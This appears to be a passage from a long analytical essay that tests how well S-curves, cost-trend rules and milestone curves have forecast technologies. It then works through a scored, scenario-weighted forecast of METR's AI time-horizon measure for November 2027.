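In 2022 Modis placed the next milestone around 2033 and named AI as a candidate. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he dates AI's emergence to 2023 and acknowledges that it came ten years earlier than he had forecast. His new curve uses 14 milestones in human history, beginning with the control of fire. It puts the next milestone of comparable importance around 2050–2052, followed by others around 2085–2092 and 2142–2163.

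Naming AI in advance was a partial success, but the forecast of a longer gap was wrong. He expected a gap of 38 years after 1995, and by his own dating it was 28. The fit also depends on that dating. If AI's milestone were the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, the gap would be 17 years, and the complexity added by the internet milestone would be about 50% above the highest point of his new curve.

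Modis himself raises the more basic doubt that milestones may seem to crowd together only because people remember recent events better than distant ones. He replies that the most important milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, and that the fit depends mainly on the six since the Renaissance. Relying mainly on six recent milestones reduces the memory problem but leaves very few points for fitting a curve with three parameters. The list combines milestones chosen by Carl Sagan, by a Nobel laureate, by Modis and a colleague, and by ChatGPT.

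The forecast of slower change will also be hard to score. If AI transforms scientific research in the 2030s, historians could disagree about whether that is a new milestone or part of the 2023 one. Modis gives no rule for deciding, and the first test of his forecast is more than twenty years away.

### Nuclear and solar power

Official forecasts of new energy sources were often worse than Marchetti's. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was 81.5 gigawatts (Smil 2006, *Energy at the Crossroads*). Forecasts by opponents of nuclear power were also far off. Amory Lovins expected new renewable sources to supply about 32 exajoules of American energy by 2000, and they supplied 3.2.

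Officials made the opposite mistake with solar power. In 2009 the International Energy Agency's main scenario projected about 244 gigawatts of world solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had roughly eight times as much by 2024. In later editions, the agency kept projecting fairly level annual installations while actual installations kept rising. CleanTechnica's *What Does Bill Gates’ Favorite Energy Guru, Vaclav Smil, Get Wrong?* (2020) attributes the error to analysts' experience with technologies that improve by getting bigger, which did not prepare them for small, mass-produced units.

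The US Energy Information Administration was just as slow to revise its coal forecasts. In 2008 it expected coal-fired electricity generation to grow. Generation began to fall immediately, but the agency did not forecast a long-term decline until 2023, according to Skeptical Science.

S-curves would have missed in the same directions as the official forecasts. Wagenvoort fitted one to nuclear data up to 1974, and its median forecast for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours, more than four times the actual 2,500. A fit to data up to 1984 did reasonably well because growth had already slowed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A fit to solar data up to 2010 gave forecasts that were too low. In both the 1974 and 2010 tests, however, the outcome fell inside the 95% prediction interval, near the bottom for nuclear and just below the top for solar.

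Nuclear output grew by about 30% a year during its rapid expansion, and solar output is growing by about 30% a year now, so growth rates alone would not have distinguished the two technologies. Berkeley Lab's *EETD energy forecasting* points out that trend projections in general do not include the causes of the trend, so they cannot adjust when those causes change. A realistic interval for an early technology therefore has to be very wide. Wagenvoort's current forecast for solar power in 2050 has a median of 80,000 terawatt-hours a year and a 90% interval from 13,000 to 470,000. Even the bottom of that range is above the 7,700 in a typical scenario from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

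Cost trends would have helped distinguish nuclear from solar. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the cost of nuclear electricity generally rose two- or threefold over its history. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

### Simple rules for costs

Researchers have tested cost forecasts more thoroughly than any other kind. These forecasts mostly rely on two rules. Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles.

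*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. As quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the study found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, typically by 2.5% a year. At long range, doubling the length of a forecast therefore roughly quadruples its logarithmic error.

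Farmer and Lafond turned Moore's law into a forecast with error bars, which they tested on 53 technologies. They assume that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the trend from the last m years and extends it from the latest cost. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock and the shocks are independent, the variance of the logarithmic error after τ years is:

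variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the second from error in the estimated trend. With K at 0.15 and ten years of data, the typical error is a factor of about 2 after ten years and 3.2 after twenty. Real shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, so Farmer and Lafond also derived a version with wider errors. Under this version, the errors for different technologies and forecast lengths fitted a single distribution well. Forecasts that started from the latest cost were also more accurate on average than those that extended a fitted trend line, especially over short periods.

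The data contain clear trend breaks, but these were not frequent or large enough to make forecasting useless. But the sample favours steady progress, because it excludes the 13 of the original 66 technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant fall.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, applied the same approach to Wright's law, with data on 51 products and technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one rule's cost forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

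### Steps in performance

A technology's performance is closer to AI capability than its cost is, but fewer researchers have tested forecasts of performance. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) tracked 14 technologies in four markets. Most improved in sudden jumps between long periods without improvement, rather than along a single S-curve. The performance paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times and sometimes never crossed.

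Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned this finding into a forecasting model in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. Their "step and wait" model estimates how long a technology will stay at its present level and how large the next jump will be. They tested it against eight other models on 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets. It predicted better than the Bass and Gompertz models. No version of Moore's law held across all the markets.

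Part of the step pattern comes from the way people record performance. The best product on the market stays the best until someone releases a better one, so any series of records has flat stretches, even if engineers improve their prototypes steadily. The result is still a reason not to read a flat stretch of one or two years as a sign that a technology is nearing its limit. The step pattern also fits the cost studies fairly well, since a random walk with a trend allows for uneven progress around a steady average.

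### The backtest on 120 technologies

Wagenvoort, Lafond, Farmer and Joel Dyer carried out the largest test of S-curves. They collected 1,362 series on the growth of technologies and kept 120. For each, they made forecasts from when the technology had reached 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of its eventual ceiling. They compared the logistic and Gompertz curves with the asymmetric curve described earlier, which grows fastest at 46% of the ceiling.

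The table converts their median errors into factors, so 2 means a forecast of twice or half the true value. Each figure averages the errors at all later stages up to the ceiling. The last column is a calculation for a forecaster who assumes that growth stops immediately.

| Share of ceiling reached | Asymmetric curve | Logistic | Gompertz | No further growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | about 9 |
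| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | about 5 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Wagenvoort describes the typical error from the 5% point as less than a factor of two, but the errors are natural logarithms, so an error of 0.9 is a factor of 2.5. Forecasts with an error of this size are still much better than assuming no growth. They are too imprecise for most investment decisions, but they can distinguish a technology that will grow tenfold from one that will barely grow.

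A forecaster who needs to be within a factor of two has to wait until a technology has covered between 10% and 25% of its rise. By the halfway point the errors are small, but the logistic curve does slightly worse than assuming that growth has ended, and the asymmetric curve does only slightly better. S-curves therefore added the most information early in the rise, when their absolute errors were largest.

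The Gompertz curve looks best in several rows because its bias toward low forecasts happened to cancel other errors. Its typical forecast from the 5% point was about half the true value. The Bass model's forecasts were also far too low, although the team adjusted that model's starting assumptions less carefully.

They also checked calibration, that is, whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For forecasts made from the 5% point, the largest gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 30 percentage points for the asymmetric curve. Too many technologies grew beyond the forecasts' likely range. They then widened the ranges, mostly upwards, which cut the gap to 14 points. They chose the amount of widening using the same 120 technologies, but the gap hardly changed when they left out each technology in turn and recalculated.

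Forecast ranges needed almost no widening for simulated technologies that followed the curve exactly. Real technologies evidently depart from the curve in ways that the model's random errors do not capture, so the probabilities from an S-curve program are usually too confident unless someone has corrected them against past cases.

The test was not entirely blind, because the team used the complete histories to choose the curve's asymmetry and one setting for its random errors. A real forecaster also wouldn't know the ceiling, and so couldn't tell which row of the table applied.

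The next table sets the main tests side by side.

| Method | Target | Span | Result | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy substitution curves (Marchetti) | Shares of oil, gas and coal | 1970s to about 2000 | Average error of 18 points | No change: 6 points |
| Logistic curve of milestones (Modis) | Date of the next milestone | 2022 to 2033 | AI in 2023, ten years early | None |
| Step and wait (Sood and colleagues) | Performance of 25 technologies | 804 yearly observations | Best predictions | Eight models, including Bass and Gompertz |
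| Wright's law (Nagy and colleagues) | Cost of 62 technologies | Varies by technology | Best of six rules | Moore's law, close behind |
| Random walk with a trend (Farmer and Lafond) | Cost of 53 technologies | Series often of 15–20 years | Errors close to the predicted sizes | Fitted trend line, less accurate |
| Asymmetric S-curve (Wagenvoort) | Growth of 120 technologies | From 5% of the ceiling upwards | Typical error 2.5-fold | Logistic 2.9-fold; no growth about 9-fold |

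### Do completed S-curves flatter the method?

The test data favor technologies that succeeded, though nobody knows by how much. Wagenvoort's team kept only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, so that they could check forecasts against a known answer. They also cut off any final decline, so a product that rose and then vanished counts as a completed rise. Many of the discarded series were duplicates or had poor data, and a less strict selection of 154 technologies gave similar results. But neither set includes technologies that attracted a few users and disappeared before anyone kept statistics.

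Suppose 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time for technologies that complete their rise, but one young technology in four collapses and ends up below the interval. Across all young technologies, the intervals then contain the outcome only about 68% of the time. Wagenvoort acknowledges the bias towards successful technologies and notes that forecasts for others could be less accurate.

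For AI, the bias matters most to forecasts of the next wave. Deep learning has already survived the stage at which most techniques fail, so a sample of successes is a tolerable comparison for its future adoption. That sample is a worse comparison for a new technique with only promising early results. Supporters of the new technique can point to deep learning, which looked unpromising for decades, but no database records the techniques that looked the same and led nowhere.

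### How far the results carry over to AI

The backtest's errors carry over best to forecasts of adoption. The Census Bureau puts the share of American firms using AI at 24.6%. If every firm eventually uses it, adoption is now almost exactly at the backtest's 25% point, where the typical error was a factor of 1.8. A central forecast that half of firms will use AI in some future year would then have a typical range of about 28% to 90%. Knowing that the ceiling is 100% would narrow that range somewhat, but forecasts that date AI adoption to the nearest year are far more precise than the record supports.

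The cost results should carry over fairly well to the price of running a model of fixed ability, although this price falls much faster than most costs. Farmer and Lafond found that costs that fall quickly also tend to fall more erratically, so a forecast of AI prices needs wider error bars than a forecast of solar module prices over the same number of years.

Capability is the hardest case. Like a cost series, METR's time horizon has no obvious ceiling and grows roughly exponentially, so the random walk with a trend is a natural alternative to any S-curve. Over the 15 months after GPT-5's release, METR's seven-month trend was too low by a factor of about four. It still did better than Ge and colleagues' single S-curve and than a forecast of no change, which was too low by a factor of about 17. In the worked example for costs, though, the typical error takes about 25 years to reach a factor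 of four.

This is a single case, and those 15 months happened to favour whichever method forecast the most growth. A proper backtest would need dozens of separate measures of AI ability, including some on which progress stalled, and forecasts made several years ahead. Epoch AI's comparison of eight kinds of curve is the closest so far, but it covered four overlapping measures and its forecasts ran only six months ahead.

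## Putting together a forecast and scoring it

Suppose a forecaster in late November 2026 wants to predict the longest 50% time horizon of any public AI model twelve months later. The forecaster starts from about 40 hours, because Faisal reports a horizon of one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. No single curve has proved reliable enough to use alone, so the forecaster combines several.

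### Three cases and their spreads

| Case | Growth in a year | Central result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace continues (doubling every 3.6 months) | 10× | 400 hours | 60% |
| Older pace returns (doubling every 7 months) | 3.3× | 130 hours | 30% |
| Growth levels off | at most 2×, centred on 1.4× | 57 hours | 10% |

Dividing twelve months by the doubling time gives the number of doublings in a year, and each growth figure is 2 raised to that number. At the recent pace, the horizon doubles 3.33 times a year, so it grows by a factor of about 10. A logistic curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling, so the limit of 2× is equivalent to assuming that AI is at or past the midpoint.

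The weights are illustrative, and the next part explains where they come from. Each case also needs a spread, partly because METR's measurements are imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. That interval covers 2.1 doublings, and a 95% interval is about 3.9 standard deviations wide, so the standard error is about 0.5 doublings. The wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. A middle value of 0.7 is reasonable for next year's measurement. It may be slightly low, because ErnestScribbler found that the intervals widen by 14% once they include the uncertainty in human completion times.

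Growth could also be somewhat faster or slower than a case assumes. To allow for both, the example uses a standard deviation of one doubling for the two cases where growth continues and 0.75 doublings for the case where it levels off. With that spread, the published figure has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 200 and 800 hours if the recent pace continues.

### How long trends last

The weight on levelling off is the hardest to choose, because no data from a growing trend show when it will end. Scott Alexander's default in Astral Codex Ten, that a poorly understood trend will last about as long again as it already has, can be written as a formula. A trend that has lasted T years will last at least t more with this probability:

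P = T/(T + t)

Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 22%.

The rule follows from assuming that the forecaster observes the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend lasts L years in total, the fraction that has already passed, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years when L is at least T + t, which means that T/L is at most T/(T + t). The probability of that is T/(T + t).

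This argument could fail in several ways. People forecast AI mainly because it is advancing quickly, so the present may not be a random moment. The result also depends on the chosen starting date. Counting from the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 lowers the chance of an end within two years to 12.5%, while counting from the faster growth that began in 2024 raises it to about 44%. The formula also implies that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. An exponent of 2 would square the probability of survival, raising the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 40%. Alexander admits to not knowing what the Pareto assumption means for AI.

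An end to a trend need not be a slowdown, either. The last change in METR's series, in 2024, was an acceleration.

The trend in this forecast began in early 2019 and is nearly eight years old, which gives an 11% chance of a change within a year. That is still too high for levelling off as defined here, because six months of growth at the recent pace would triple the horizon. Growth would have to stop within 3.6 months for the horizon to no more than double, and under the rule the chance of that is only 4%. The example uses 10%, near the top of the range from 4% to 11%, to leave room for a deliberate slowdown, an idea that Nguyen and Fithian note reached the front pages of American newspapers in the summer of 2026.

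The same rule can set the other two weights. The recent pace is about two and a half years old, so it has a 29% chance of changing within a year. Levelling off accounts for 10% of that, which leaves 19% for a return to the older pace. The remaining 71% is the weight on the recent pace continuing.

Forecasters should override these figures when they know a date or a quantity that does not come from the trend itself. Computing supply is the best candidate, because chips on order and data centres under construction largely determine how much computing power companies will have next year. Alexander reports that forecasters who study this supply expect the present rate of scaling to be possible for another few years. A sudden halt in 2027 is therefore less likely than the rule suggests, unless a large project loses its funding or its power connection. Researchers have also repeatedly found new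 ways to generate training data, but nobody knows how long that will continue, so forecasters can keep the default for data.

Evidence about research effort is mixed. Companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning faster than their total computing power, which favours a return to the older pace. But METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, which favours the recent pace or something faster. The example forecast moves about ten percentage points of probability from the recent pace to the older one. Someone who gives METR's study more weight could reasonably move them back.

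### The combined forecast

Let x be the number of doublings over the year and Φ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The chance of x doublings or fewer is:

F(x) = 0.6 Φ(x − 3.33) + 0.3 Φ(x − 1.71) + 0.1 Φ((x − 0.5)/0.75)

The median is the x at which F equals one half, which can be found by trial and error in a spreadsheet. At x = 2.67 the three terms are about 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10, which sum to one half, so the median is 2.67 doublings, or about 250 hours. F reaches 10% at about 60 hours and 90% at about 790 hours. The 80% interval therefore runs from a week and a half to nearly five months of human work.

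Changing the weights moves the median less than one might expect. Moving ten points back to the recent pace raises it to about 290 hours, and moving ten points from the recent pace to levelling off lowers it to about 200 hours.

All three cases leave out a further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away. Measured horizons could also accelerate without such self-improvement. Cotra describes a colleague's proposal that a task's difficulty depends on how long it would take a large team, not one person. Long projects split well among many people, so if the proposal is right, horizons measured in one person's hours should start to grow faster than exponentially. Adding a fourth case in which horizons double every 2.4 months, with 10% of the weight taken from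 the recent-pace case, would raise the median only to about 270 hours but the top of the interval to about 1,070.

### Updating after six months

By May 2027 the central paths reach about 127 hours at the recent pace, 72 at the older pace and 50 if growth is levelling off. Bayes' rule multiplies each case's old weight by how probable the new measurement is in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a normal error, that probability is proportional to:

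exp(−d²/(2s²))

Here d is the gap between the measurement and the case's path, in doublings, and s is the standard deviation of the gap. A measurement error of 0.7, plus some variation in growth over six months, makes s about 0.8.

Suppose METR publishes a figure of 80 hours. The gaps are 0.67 doublings for the recent pace, 0.14 for the older pace and 0.68 for levelling off. The formula turns these into 0.71, 0.98 and 0.70. Multiplying by the old weights gives 0.42, 0.30 and 0.07, which rescale to new weights of 54%, 37% and 9%. The table adds two other possible measurements.

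| Figure published in May 2027 | Recent pace | Older pace | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 21% | 51% | 28% |
| 80 hours | 54% | 37% | 9% |
| 160 hours | 82% | 16% | 2% |

A figure of 80 hours almost exactly matches the older pace's prediction, yet the recent pace remains the most likely case. The new weights lower the median for November only from 250 to about 230 hours. A fuller calculation, which also shifts each path a little towards the measurement, gives about 210. With a smaller measurement error of 0.2 doublings, the same figure would have cut the weight on the recent pace to about a third. But measurements may become less precise. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

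Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how easy it is to react more strongly. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours. In March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra raised the median to more than 100 hours, if it could still be measured. The November figure was about 40 hours. Unless a much stronger public model appears in December, the original median was too low by a factor of about 1.7 and the revision too high by a factor of 2.5 or more. Cotra also based the revision on agents having built a web browser and a C compiler, and warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. But METR's interval was wide enough that the model could still have been on the older trend.

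### Scoring the result

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely. If the score were the probability given to whatever happened, that person would do best by claiming 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores the natural logarithm of that probability, they would do best by claiming 70%. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare formulas for predicting which tasks an AI system completes, and the same rules work for forecasts that specify a date.

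Because the outcome is a quantity rather than an event, the score is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density per doubling, evaluated at the published figure. Higher scores are better. The forecast is compared with an exponential trend that doubles every 3.6 months and has the same spread of one doubling.

| Horizon in November 2027 | Combined forecast | Plain trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
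| 60 hours | −2.11 | −4.70 | +2.59 |
| 130 hours | −1.62 | −2.25 | +0.63 |
| 400 hours | −1.30 | −0.92 | −0.38 |
| 1,000 hours | −2.27 | −1.78 | −0.49 |

The combined forecast scores better than the plain trend if the horizon is below about 205 hours. Its score can never be worse by more than 0.51, because the plain trend has a 60% weight in it and the natural logarithm of 0.6 is −0.51. Hedging therefore lowers the score only a little if the trend continues and raises it a lot if the trend breaks.

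One result is not enough to tell which method is better. A difference of 0.63 means that the combined forecast gave the outcome about 1.9 times the density that the trend did, and luck could easily produce that. An average advantage of 0.3 over ten independent forecasts would be stronger evidence, because it adds up to 3, or a factor of about 20 in density. But forecasts of ten AI benchmarks for the same date would not be independent, because one good or bad year for the technology would affect them all.

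### How far off recent forecasts were

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts against events. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting geopolitics, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

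| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
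| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The forecasts for revenue and the time horizon were off by five to eight months. The two test scores came at least a year earlier than forecast, and the mathematics result about 28 years earlier. Percentage points are a poor guide to the size of a miss, because a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The Fisher–Pry scale implies roughly this, but Todd had not fully appreciated it.

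Some forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. According to Todd, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario took about 16 to 18 months. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

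The review mostly compares central estimates with outcomes and applies no proper scoring rule, so it is better evidence of the direction of the errors than of whether people's intervals were wide enough. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside the stated interval, and the other two predicted slower progress than occurred. Many of the errors share a cause. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends.

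The combined forecast could be repeating this mistake, since its median of 250 hours lies between the results of the two trends. But the faster trend now has more than two years of data behind it, and this time the forecast includes a 32% chance of exceeding the 400 hours which that trend implies. Todd also regrets giving too little weight to further acceleration. That is a good reason to add the fourth case but, as Cotra's revision shows, a weaker reason to raise every forecast because the last few were too low.

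### Writing the forecast down

A forecast has to specify which version of its measure it uses. METR's January 2026 task revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 0.6 doublings, nearly as much as the measurement error in the example, and its March correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The forecast above should refer to METR's November 2026 tasks and method. If METR changes either, the forecaster should wait for a model measured both ways and use it to convert the new figure before updating or scoring. An error that is constant across models matters much less. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that 80% horizons are overstated about tenfold, but calculates that correcting this would move forecast dates by no more than about a year. The forecast should also say that it covers METR's tasks, because Naam found far shorter horizons on work inside AI companies.

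The forecast needs two deadlines, one for the model's release and one for the publication of its result, because METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks. METR also does not measure every model. Its results page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published horizon. A workable rule would count public models released by 20 November 2027 whose results appear by the end of January 2028.

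METR may only be able to give a lower limit, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is then the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to values above that limit. If METR reported "at least 160 hours", that probability would be 66% for the combined forecast and 91% for the plain trend.

A new wave needs a definition before anyone sees the data, or every surprise will become one. For this forecast, it could mean that all of the following happen:

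- The horizon exceeds 800 hours, twice what the recent pace predicts.
- At least two companies' models grow faster than the recent pace for a year.
- Developers can name the technique responsible, and models trained with it do much better than similar models trained without it.

The forecast itself gives the first condition about a 10% chance, so a high figure alone would be weak evidence of a new wave.

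The forecaster should also state which result would show that the estimate of AI's stage was wrong. A good threshold here is about 130 hours. A published figure above it has only about a 5% chance if AI has passed its midpoint, and a figure below it is equally unlikely if the recent pace continues. Testing claims about a more distant ceiling requires a later date. The earlier example of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2,000 hours reaches about 340 hours by November 2027, compared with 400 for the plain exponential, and METR could not reliably measure that difference. The two curves don't differ by a factor of two until mid-2028, when the logistic curve reaches its midpoint.
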